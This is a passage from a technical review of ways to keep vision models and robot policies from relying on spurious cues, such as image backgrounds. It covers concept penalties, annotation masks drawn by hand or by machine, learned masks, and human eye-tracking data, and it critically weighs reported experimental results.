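- Shuffle replaces the component of $z$ along $v$ with the component from another randomly chosen image, and takes the change in the score.

For a linear score, all of these are zero under the same condition, but networks are not linear. Let $b=v\cdot z$ be +1 on water and −1 on land, and compare the score $b$ with the function $h(b)$ from the previous section, which is flat near both values and rises steeply in between:

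| Score | Gradient penalty | Gradient-times-input penalty | Shuffle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $h(b)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both scores depend entirely on the background. Shuffle gives both the same penalty because it changes water to land in one step, while the gradient measures miss the steep part of $h$.

The network was DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels, followed by a small classifier (the readout) that turns the encoder's output into a score. Ordinary training of all layers gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Applying the penalties to the encoder's final output gave between 93% and 97.7%. Applying them at an earlier layer, the ninth block, gave between 85.9% (gradient times input) and 93.8% (shuffle).

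The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. In a test with the encoder frozen, using the difference of means as the direction gave about 90%, and using the weights of a logistic classifier trained on the same images gave about 80%.

These improvements are large, but the dataset suits the method, since real photographs would need editing to show the same bird on two backgrounds. Background swapping reached about 92% on a similar test with a different network, so the concept penalty is more useful when the cue can't be cut out of the image. Fel and colleagues also report that the penalty worked on chest X-rays and reduced sycophancy in language models, but the bird experiments show its effect on the network most clearly.

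### How the background moves to another direction

Dreyer and colleagues froze every layer up to the one where they measured the direction, so the direction could not change during training. If the encoder can change, it can start to represent the background along a different direction that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, let $b$ be the background and $c$ the bird, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the encoder produce $z=(b,\,c)$.

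1. The background moves the activation along $v_0=(1,0)$. The penalty drives the readout's weight on that coordinate to zero. The weights are then (0, 1) and the score is $c$.
2. In the training images the background still predicts the label. Unless the fit is already perfect, adding some background to the score would lower the task loss. Gradient descent can't do this through the first coordinate, so it changes the encoder to $z=(b,\;c+0.5b)$.
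3. The score is now $c+0.5b$, so the model uses the background again. The slope along $v_0$ is still zero, and so is the penalty.
4. Recomputing the difference of means exposes the change. Going from land to water now moves the activation by (2, 1), which gives the unit direction (0.89, 0.45). The slope of the score along it is 0.45, so the penalty is positive again. Readout weights of (−0.5, 1) would bring it to zero and return the score to $c$.

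Fel and colleagues derive the speed of this process in a linear model where the old direction is blocked completely, the limiting case of a very strong penalty. The new encoding grows along the direction that the readout already uses for the core features, at a rate proportional to the correlation between the model's remaining errors and the cue. Growth therefore starts at once and stops when the errors no longer correlate with the cue. A higher learning rate speeds up the growth.

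They found the same movement in DINOv2. When they kept the penalty on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background's actual direction drifted away from the penalized one. In their main experiments, they therefore recomputed the direction from the 64 pairs every 100 training steps.

A separate experiment varied the interval between updates, using gradient times input at the final layer. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy was about 85% before the first update, rose to about 95% after it and stayed there. Each update sharply reduced the model's reliance on the background, and the next update came before much of that reliance returned. With 5,000 steps between updates, the reliance returned each time, and accuracy temporarily dropped further after each update. The right interval therefore depends on how fast the encoder is changing, and a higher learning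 rate requires more frequent updates.

Updating the cue's direction more often is not always better, at least for methods that delete the direction instead of penalizing it. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues re-estimated and deleted the direction at least every 10 steps. A linear detector then found almost no trace of the cue, but the model was still 80% accurate, above the 65% that was the best possible without the cue. The network had encoded the cue nonlinearly. For example, if the activation is $(c,\;bc)$ and all four combinations of $b$ and $c$ are equally common, its average is the same for both backgrounds, but multiplying the coordinates gives $b$. Later layers can learn to do something similar. The simulation was run only once, but LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept, had a comparable result at the ninth block of DINOv2. A nonlinear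 detector still identified the background almost perfectly there, and linear detectors worked again two layers later.

### Not using the background and not representing it

A classifier can stop relying on the background in two ways. The readout can stop using it while the encoder still represents it, or the encoder can stop representing it. Worst-group accuracy can be equally high in both cases.

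The form of the penalty influences whether the network learns to ignore the background or to erase it from its representation. Suppose the background component $v\cdot z$ is ±1 and the slope of the score along $v$ is 0.5. The gradient penalty is $0.5^2=0.25$, and only a smaller slope reduces it. Penalizing gradient times input also gives 0.25, but this penalty can be removed by shrinking either the slope or the background component to zero. Since the encoder produces the background component, this second penalty directly trains the encoder to erase the background.

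Fel and colleagues saw this difference at the final layer of DINOv2, where they tracked the average activation for each of the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient penalty, the four averages moved but stayed separate. Under gradient times input, with regular updates of the direction, the land and water averages for each kind of bird merged. A new nonlinear detector trained on those activations also failed to find the background, which is much better evidence of erasure than the failure of a linear one. At the ninth block, however, the background remained easy to detect under all the penalties.

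Erasing the background is harmless if the network will only classify birds, but it makes the encoder less useful for tasks that need the background, such as sorting photographs by habitat. Treating $v\cdot z$ as a constant when computing the update prevents this erasure, because the penalty can then change only the slope. Freezing the encoder prevents both erasure and re-encoding. With DINOv2 frozen, all seven penalties still gave worst-group accuracies above 94%, so there was little reason to let the encoder change for this task. Freezing would be less attractive if the pretrained encoder represented the core feature poorly.

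### Rules that depend on what is in the image

Concept penalties can also be conditional. Fel and colleagues multiply the penalty on one concept by an indicator that is 1 when another concept is present, so the model has to ignore the first concept only in that context. They tested this on ImageNet classes with a frozen DINOv3 encoder. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, so nobody had to draw masks.

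For English springers, a breed of dog, the rule was to rely on the tongue when it is visible and otherwise on the ears. Grad-CAM maps were consistent with the rule, but maps of this kind are weak evidence, so the researchers also covered parts of the images and measured how far the class score fell. One rule for golf balls was to rely on the tee if there is one and otherwise on the ball. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the score by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a second model, trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the score by about 50%, and covering the tee did not lower it.

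A golf tee is a poor reason to classify something as a golf ball, and another rule made the model rely on a watermark. The penalty enforces sensible and foolish rules equally well, so the result depends on whether the person writing the rule knows which features are relevant.

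## How many annotations are needed, how exact, and who makes them

All the methods described so far need someone to mark what is irrelevant, and how long this takes depends on the format. An annotator makes an exact mask by tracing the outline of a region in every image. A bounding box takes two clicks, at opposite corners, but usually includes some of the area around the region. A scribble, which is a rough line drawn across a region, is also quick but marks only part of it.

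The format that takes the least work is one rule for a whole dataset. In Iris-Cancer, one rule to ignore the four flower columns covered every record, and it would have taken no more work for a million records. But such a rule works only if the cue is always in the same column or position, or has an attribute that the model already represents, such as "grey".

Zaidan and colleagues found that marking reasons in text roughly doubled the time per review. Rao and colleagues say that boxes are much cheaper than exact outlines, without giving a figure, but that even boxes can be expensive when only an expert can draw them. Some datasets come with boxes, but these may not be tight enough to help. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used ImageNet's own boxes to separate objects from backgrounds and found that some cover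 almost the whole photograph, which leaves hardly anything outside them to mark as irrelevant.

### How few are enough

Rao and colleagues used boxes for only 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images, or 25 photographs. The share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the classification score fell by 0.3. Boxes for 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes for all of them. These gains are in attribution, and the effect on predictions may be smaller. With boxes for 1% of the images, the Waterbirds model still did little better than guessing on its worst group.

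In the logistic model from earlier sections, a few masks can be enough because all training examples share one weight on the cue. Masking a fifth of the examples divides the total penalty by five, and multiplying $\lambda$ by five restores it exactly. In a network, a penalty on the masked images affects the unmasked ones only if the network processes the cue in much the same way in both. This is likely for a grey swatch that is always in a corner, but less likely for a cue that varies a lot, since a random fifth of the images may include few examples of its rarer forms.

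Ghitu and colleagues' method, R4, bounds the gradient on marked features throughout a region. They claim it needs masks on just 20% of training examples. They tested this on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy DERM, a set of skin images to which they added coloured corner swatches. When they removed training images and masks together, the certified variant lost less than 10% in worst-group accuracy on either dataset. When they kept all the Decoy MNIST images and removed only masks, its accuracy stayed level until no masks were left. The random and adversarial variants declined more, and the older methods fastest.

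The comparison with older methods doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer masks, because the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. A run with 20% of the masks had a fifth of the usual weight decay. On Decoy MNIST, the older methods depend far more on weight decay than on the number of masks, so the weaker weight decay probably caused their steep decline. On Decoy DERM, however, most methods got slightly worse with fewer masks even at a fixed weight decay.

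Ghitu and colleagues also cite the ISIC skin images, where fewer than half the training images have masks and the random variant raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 78.2%. But those masks are on the non-cancerous images that contain patches, which are the ones that need masks, so ISIC doesn't test what happens when masks are missing from images that contain the cue. The 20% figure is therefore well supported for the certified variant on corner swatches, but much less so for cues that vary.

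### Which errors matter

Annotators who work quickly make mistakes, so Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks in four ways:

- Enlarging the masks did the most damage, because they then covered core features as well.
- Shifting them slightly also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large.
- Moving them far from the swatch did harm too, though large gradients in the wrongly marked regions partly made up for it.
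- Shrinking them had little effect on R4.

The last result is surprising, because every pixel of a swatch reveals the label and a shrunken mask leaves some of those pixels unpenalized. Perhaps intact masks on other images covered the same pixels. The researchers conclude that practitioners should prioritize the quality of masks over their quantity.

Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% during training, which had almost no effect on the energy loss, which rewards the share of attribution inside the box. Their boxes mark what is *relevant*, so enlarging them marks less of the image as irrelevant, whereas enlarging Ghitu and colleagues' masks, which did cause damage, marks more. In both studies, it was safer to mark too little as irrelevant than too much.

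The uniform loss did markedly worse with larger boxes. If the box in the four-cell example from the section on attribution penalties grows to include a third cell, which contains background, a model that uses only the bird still gets a perfect energy score of −1. Its uniform loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because that loss is lowest when attribution covers the whole box. However, a model that uses the third cell now also gets an energy score of −1, so with the energy loss a loose box gives no protection against a cue right beside the object, such as a coloured patch next to a lesion.

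### Labelling neurons instead of images

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reduced the labour by asking people about neurons. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because the neurons in the last hidden layer of such a network tend to respond to things people can recognize. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, multiply each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class score, and keep the five neurons with the largest products.
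2. Show five crowd workers the five images that activate a neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responds and versions of the images altered to activate it more. The workers say whether it responds to the main object, a separate object or the background.
3. Take the majority answer. "Main object" makes the feature core for that class, and either of the others makes it spurious.
4. Apply that answer to the 65 images of the class that activate the neuron most, using the neuron's activation map in each image as the mask.

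The 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of class and neuron, and workers judged 160 of them spurious. About 5,800 answers produced masks for 52,521 images. To check that a neuron responds to the same thing in all 65 images, the researchers showed workers the five that activated it most and the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers saw the same thing in both sets.

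Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and more than a million images. They found 630 spurious features among 5,000, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious. They repeated the check on the top 260 images per feature, and nobody checked the masks beyond those. The check succeeded for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so roughly one spurious feature in eight may have masks that mark different things in different images.

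The masks were still good enough to train on. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions in about half the batches and penalized input gradients there. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 75%. The gradient penalty alone raised accuracy with noise to 54.4%. Before testing, they enlarged each core mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction because the originals often missed part of the object.

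### Masks drawn from a text description

Newer systems can draw a mask from a phrase. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) used such masks to retrain vision transformers with no manual annotation. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, listed visible concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. Grounded-SAM, which finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searched for them in 30 images per class. A concept was kept if Grounded-SAM found it in at least 15% of those images and the concepts covered enough of the object. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. Each image's mask was the union of the regions outlined for its concepts.

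The researchers fine-tuned each model on three images per class, 1,500 in all. They computed attributions with AttnLRP, which passes the output score backwards through the transformer and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The loss raises attribution inside the mask and lowers it outside. It also includes a term that treats the model's own prediction as the correct label, because accuracy drops without that term.

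The table gives the accuracy of one model, ViT-B, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and three harder sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard models get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 35.5% |
| Outlines of whole objects | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% | 36.0% |
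| Concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

The gains carried over to classes that were not in the fine-tuning set. Averaged over four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for these classes and by 7.3 points for the classes in the set. The models therefore seem to have learned something general about backgrounds, but these test sets contain no planted cue that would show what changed.

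Elisha and colleagues conclude that concepts guide a model better than whole objects do. The evidence for this is weak on ImageNet-A, because another table in the paper lists 24.1% for ViT-B with concept masks, the same as for whole objects. Most of the benefit on ImageNet-A came from marking the rest of the image as irrelevant. In the same table, accuracy fell to 19.1% without the loss term that lowers attribution outside the mask, but did not change without the term that raises attribution inside it.

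Machine-drawn outlines can apparently replace human ones for everyday objects. Outlines that Grounded-SAM drew from the class name alone gave nearly the same results as human outlines. However, the system often misses parts that fill less than 2% of the image, and it can't outline a concept like "aggressive behaviour". For medical and satellite images, the researchers recommend specialized language models or lists written by experts, so expertise is still needed in the fields where it is most expensive.

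### Learning the masks along with the classifier

Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, also do without human masks. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second small network, the masker, which produces a mask $M(x)$ with values near 1 where it finds the image relevant. Training alternates between the two networks. With the classifier fixed, the masker learns to bring this difference close to 1:

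$$f_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big)-f_y\big(x\odot(1-M(x))\big)$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, so a good mask keeps enough of the input for the classifier to predict that class and leaves nothing useful outside. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The masker is then held fixed while the classifier learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

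They compared sources of masks on eight datasets, four collections of everyday photographs and four sets of wildlife pictures from different locations. The averages below are over all eight:

| Masks used in training | Average accuracy | Datasets with higher accuracy than without masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | – |
| SAM, a general segmentation model | 82.1% | 2 of 8 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 82.4% | 4 of 8 |
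| Learned with the classifier | 84.2% | 6 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues write that even the SAM and brightness masks improved performance, but accuracy mostly fell in their own results. The SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets, which is the paper's most direct evidence that poor masks do harm. SAM had no description of the task, and its masks were sometimes fragmented or nearly empty, or marked the surroundings of a dog instead of the dog. Even so, it is odd that the brightness masks did slightly better on average, since brightness has little to do with relevance. The differences are small, and the table doesn't report variation between runs.

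A separate test in the paper blurred everything outside the mask before classification. All five trained models were more accurate with the learned masks than with SAM's. This shows that the learned masks keep more of what classifiers use, but not that training on SAM's masks is harmful. The paper also proves that, on data like the training data, the best predictor restricted to some of the relevant features can't have a lower expected error than the best one with access to all of them. A mask that cuts off part of the object can therefore reduce accuracy even if it removes every irrelevant cue.

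When the researchers trained on one photograph collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the best of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations and did worse than ordinary training in the other four. It averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

On strongly confounded data, ALIGN could make a classifier rely more on the confounder, because nothing in the method specifies which features are relevant. Suppose a classifier relies on the Decoy MNIST swatch and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 from the swatch alone and 0.10 from the rest of the image. A mask over the swatch then scores 0.85, and a mask over the digit scores −0.85. The masker would learn to mark the swatch as relevant, and the classifier would then learn to rely on it more.

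### Who decides what is irrelevant

When a machine draws the outlines, someone still has to decide which features the model may use, and reasonable people disagree about this. The workers in Singla and Feizi's study judged water to be spurious for "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 relied on it heavily. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy on that class by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to the core regions lowered it by at most 4.6%. But Elisha and colleagues give water as an example of legitimate evidence for a duck. Which view is right depends on whether the model will have to recognize ducks on land.

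Whether a feature is irrelevant can also depend on the class. Singla and colleagues found a neuron, probably for mountains, that is spurious for ibex, ski and marmot but core for valley and volcano. They also note that a flame counts as spurious for "matchstick", though it may be the best evidence when its glare hides the match. For that reason, their training objective uses ordinary training for images without a core mask.

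When workers label neurons instead of individual images, one mistake can affect many masks. If three of five workers misjudge a neuron, the mistake goes into all 65 of its masks. In the larger dataset it can affect every training image of the class, and collecting more images doesn't dilute it. When annotators mark images one by one and get 5% of them wrong independently, the other 95% can still be used to penalize reliance on the cue.

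A language model's list of concepts carries the same risk, because the loss treats everything outside the listed concepts as irrelevant. The automatic checks are unlikely to catch a bad entry. Elisha and colleagues' first check keeps concepts that appear often in images of a class, and spurious cues also appear often. Their second check, on how well the concepts cover the object, rejected nothing that had passed the first. But a person could read all 1,852 concepts, and deleting a bad one would correct every mask that includes it.

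## Eye-tracking data as a training signal

Drawing masks adds work to labelling. Eye tracking could provide annotations with little extra effort, because a person who labels an image or steers a robot has to look at the image anyway. A gaze recording shows which parts someone looked at during the task, so it's closer to a mask of relevant features than to one of irrelevant features.

### From fixations to a loss

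The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jumps to another. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, use a typical procedure for turning fixations into a training target. They tracked the eyes of 20 people who steered a two-armed robot while watching its camera images. They put a small Gaussian blur at each gaze point, add up the blurs over a short time window, and total the result within each of the patches into which the robot's model divides the image. Dividing by the overall total gives a map $G$ that sums to one. The model's attention weights over the same patches, $S$, also sum to one. Training then minimizes

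$$L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

where $L_{\text{action}}$ is the ordinary loss for copying the person's actions. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps are identical. The finished model needs no eye tracker.

Suppose an image has four patches: the core feature, a patch the person glanced at, a spurious cue and a blank area. The person spent 80% of the time on the core feature and 20% on the second patch, so $G=(0.8,\,0.2,\,0,\,0)$.

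| Model's attention | Core | Glanced at | Cue | Blank | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly on the cue | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 30% on the cue | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 30% on the blank area | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Almost all on the core | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

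The loss steers attention away from the cue only because the person didn't look there, so it penalizes attention on the cue exactly as much as attention on the blank area. More worryingly, in the last row, a model that attends almost entirely to the core feature gets a worse score than one with 30% of its attention on the cue. This is because the first model neglects a patch that the person glanced at, perhaps for no good reason.

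The loss also acts on attention weights, which are a poor measure of reliance. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that gaze training raised the share of a model's ten most attended patches inside the human gaze map from 42% to 68%. This shows that the training changed attention as intended, but not that it changed what the model relies on.

### What a fixation means

Eye movements are less deliberate than the sharpening that produced HINT's human maps, and a fixation can have many causes. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also look at things to rule them out, as when someone searching a crowd for one person looks at many others first. People also look back at a place to avoid having to remember it, and a model may not need to do that. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) adds that some of a clinician's fixations result from fatigue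 or habit.

A missing fixation is just as ambiguous. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* that a radiologist may skip a region because it is normal or because they have already found enough evidence elsewhere. A normal-looking region can still be evidence about the diagnosis, so marking every unfixated region as irrelevant would be a mistake.

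Gaze also depends on the task. Sarch and colleagues cite Yarbus's 1967 finding that different questions about the same picture produce different patterns of fixation. *GazeVaLM* (2026) makes it possible to study this in radiology. Sixteen radiologists viewed the same 60 chest X-rays, half of them computer-generated, for two tasks, making a diagnosis and judging whether the image was real. Gaze recorded for one of these tasks could be a misleading target for a model trained on the other.

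In tasks that involve movement, gaze precedes action. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that people clearing a table with a robot looked at the next object a median of 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it. The gaze in a given frame may therefore have little to do with the action in that frame.

A gaze map, like a mask, can't separate an object's shape from its colour. People may also look at a cue because it is conspicuous, even if it is irrelevant.

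### Does it have to be human gaze?

A gaze loss could help for reasons unrelated to what the person saw. It concentrates the model's attention, and people often look near the centre of an image, where the important object tends to be. Researchers can test for this by training on a fixed map of the centre, or on shuffled gaze, where each image is paired with fixations recorded on a different one. If either works as well as the real recordings, the gain doesn't depend on where people looked in each image.

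Pani and colleagues included a centre map among their comparisons. On six tasks, with 100 trials per task, the robot's average success rate depended on the target for its attention:

| Target for the attention | Success |
|---|---|
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze estimated by an existing model | 67.2% |
| No target | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

Human gaze did best on every task, and the centre map did worse than no target, which is good evidence that the content of the maps matters. But estimated gaze gave more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit may be available without recording anyone's gaze. The results also depended on the weight of the loss, and were best with $\lambda=0.001$. Average success fell to 58.0% at 0.01, slightly below training without gaze, and to 38.0% at 10.

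In a larger test on 18 tasks, gaze raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%. Half of the trials changed the scene, for example by moving objects or adding distractors. The gain was 10 percentage points in the changed scenes and 11 in the familiar ones. If gaze had helped mainly by reducing reliance on spurious cues, we'd expect a larger gain in the changed scenes. It seems more likely that gaze helped the robot locate small targets in either setting.

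Zhou and colleagues used gaze as an input instead of a constraint. During training, they drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the human operator had looked. After training, a small network predicted where a person would look and drew the crosshair there. Across six tasks, success averaged 26.3% with ordinary training, 33.3% with an attention loss like the one above, and 56.0% with the crosshair. The attention loss lowered success on two tasks, including towel folding, where success fell from 42% to 20%.

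They then took the policy trained to stack bowls and removed the crosshair only at test time. Its success fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% of the policy trained with the attention loss and above the 38% from ordinary training. So seeing the crosshair during the task seems to help, and training with it seems to help even when it is later removed. Both conclusions are tentative because each figure comes from 50 trials of a single trained policy, and a gap of 14 points between two such figures could be chance.

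The researchers compared different crosshairs on another task, catching a rolling ball:

| Position of the crosshair | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |
| Ball's position about half a second later, extrapolated | 38% |
| Ball's current position | 12% |
| Random | 10% |
| No crosshair | 14% |

A random crosshair didn't help, so the gain isn't a side effect of drawing on the image. Marking the ball itself didn't help either. Information about where the ball was going did help, and a simple extrapolation supplied much of it without any human gaze. With 50 trials each, the remaining advantage of human gaze over extrapolation is uncertain.

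### Following every fixation

Sarch and colleagues tested how closely a model should follow human gaze. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded images. A large model then wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem, attaching an image location to each step. The researchers varied how the large model had to use the recorded fixations, and trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze.

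Alignment in the table measures how much better, in bits per fixation, the locations in the model's reasoning predict human fixations than a uniform guess does. One half of the human data scores 1.97 on this measure when used to predict the other half.

| Use of fixations in the training solutions | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
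|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as optional suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Requiring a reasoning step for every fixation gave the closest match to human gaze before reinforcement learning, but accuracy was 8.3 points lower than with no gaze data. The model had learned to keep re-examining places and often confused itself. Accuracy was highest when the solution-writing model could ignore fixations and add its own locations.

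When the model had to follow every fixation, shuffling the fixations between images made no difference to accuracy. The paper recommends treating fixations as optional suggestions, but it reports no shuffled control for that method. The method scored only 1.1 points higher than using no gaze data, and this advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning.

Gaze had a lasting effect on the locations the model cited. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of them were on or near the right target with optional gaze suggestions, compared with 79.8% without gaze. This is useful for checking the model's reasoning, but the locations are part of its written output, so they don't establish which parts of the image determined its answer.

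### A planted cue in Atari games

Unlike these experiments, *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) planted a spurious cue, in a study of imitation learning. In behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, a model learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. The model may learn the wrong cause for an action. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a model can learn to brake when the light is on, and then never start braking on its own.

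GABRIL adds a loss on the last convolutional layer. It averages the magnitude of the activations at each position, normalizes the result into a map, enlarges it to the size of the image, and penalizes the squared difference between the map and a gaze mask. The mask combines gaze from the current frame with gaze from earlier and later frames. Later frames are useful because gaze precedes action. In the Atari experiments, each frame of distance multiplies the weight of a gaze point by 0.7, so a point three frames away counts about a third as much as one in the current frame.

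Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is unaffected by the cue if the expert's gaze is unaffected by it and the policy's internal representation can be recovered from the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts sometimes look at distractions, and a gaze map leaves out information needed to choose an action. The proof therefore motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee anything about the trained model.

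They recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play on 15 Atari games. In the confounded version, the training images also displayed the player's previous action, which is usually a good guess at the next one. The table gives the average improvement in score over behaviour cloning:

| Method | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GRIL, which predicts gaze coordinates as a side task | 5.2% | 12.8% |
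| OREO, which randomly hides objects and uses no gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |

GABRIL's advantage was larger when the cue was present, as expected if gaze discourages the model from using the cue. But the effect appears modest. Averaged over the games, the cue lowered behaviour cloning's score by about 30% and GABRIL's by about 22%. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the cue scored lower than behaviour cloning without it. Some of GABRIL's lead in the confounded games comes from playing better in general.

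The study has no shuffled-gaze or centre-map control, so part of the improvement could come from concentrating the activations rather than from the gaze data itself. A map of where players usually look in each game would be a demanding comparison. GABRIL also did better than the other methods in a driving simulator, improving on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

The method can't address one form of the problem, in which a model that sees several frames infers the previous action from how things moved rather than from a display of it. This motion cue has no separate region of the image that gaze data could teach the model to ignore.

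### Gaze as an input to an image classifier

*Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) presents gaze as a remedy for shortcuts in image classification. Its example is a classifier that associated people with the labels "bus" and "horse". Twenty participants looked at enlarged versions of all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 for five seconds each, about 83 hours of viewing in total. Collecting gaze data therefore adds little work only when people would be looking at the images anyway.

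Their network encodes the eye's path over each image and combines it with features from an ordinary image classifier. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.2% with a vision transformer and from 71.0% to 81.8% with a ResNet-50.

This is weak evidence about shortcuts. The network receives gaze for the test images too, so a person has to look at each image first. That person has probably recognized the object, and their gaze may reveal something about the answer. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so backgrounds that helped the network classify images in training still help in testing. Without a shuffled-gaze control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the extra layers.

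### Radiologists' gaze

Radiology suits this approach because expert annotations are expensive and radiologists already look closely at every image as part of their job. Two public datasets pair chest X-rays with recordings of radiologists' eye movements. For EGD-CXR, described in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, one radiologist read 1,083 X-rays, divided equally between normal lungs, pneumonia and heart failure. REFLACX has 3,032 recordings of five radiologists reading 2,616 images, according to *Seeing through experts' eyes*. The five radiologists dictated a report while the tracker ran, then drew ellipses around the abnormalities.

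The radiologist's dictation helps explain why they looked at a particular area. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* builds a separate heatmap for each abnormality, from fixations around the time the radiologist mentioned it. A single heatmap for the whole reading would mix the evidence for every finding. The researchers tried various time windows, including some that started 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds before the mention.

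Early work mostly aimed to reduce the number of labels needed. *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision* penalized disagreement between the regions where a labeller looked longest and those that most influenced the model. In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification Using Gaze Data*, Saab and colleagues (2021) collected gaze during clinicians' normal work on tasks such as finding collapsed lungs in X-rays and metastases in brain scans. Their method, Gaze-MTL, raised AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 2.4 percentage points over several baselines. *Follow My Eye* (2022) found that matching a network's heatmaps to gaze reduced overfitting with only 400 training images, 100 of them with gaze.

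These gains show that gaze can make training more efficient, but not that it reduces reliance on spurious cues. Centre bias is also a serious possibility with chest X-rays. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) analysed 41 X-rays that five radiologists had each read. On a grid of 16 squares, the radiologists consistently looked longest at the four in the middle, over the lungs and heart. A fixed map of the chest would therefore resemble the gaze on almost any image. Swapping gaze between patients would be a good control, because it keeps the emphasis on the lungs and heart but removes anything specific to one patient's disease.

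Li, Wu and colleagues use the order of fixations as well as their positions. Their model, GazeWorld, learns to predict its own representation of the next patch the radiologist looked at, given the patches so far. A second part predicts the patches the radiologist never looked at. With 1% of the labels in CheXpert, a large X-ray dataset, GazeWorld reached an AUROC of 78.4. EGMA, an earlier method that uses gaze without its order, reached 71.2 with the same kind of network, starting weights and gaze data. MedCLIP, which supplied those weights, reached 74.7 without any gaze data, so EGMA did worse than its starting point. The comparison suggests that how a method uses gaze matters a great deal, but it doesn't test whether a radiologist's order is better than an arbitrary one.

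Radiologists also differ from one another in where they look. Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, studied eight of them, three still in training, who had each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times. The areas two readers viewed overlapped by only 41% of their combined area. The researchers darkened the parts of each image that a reader had not looked at and trained whole networks on the darkened images. They then retrained only the last layers on the original images. They tested the networks on grading the severity of lung disease in 2,897 other X-rays.

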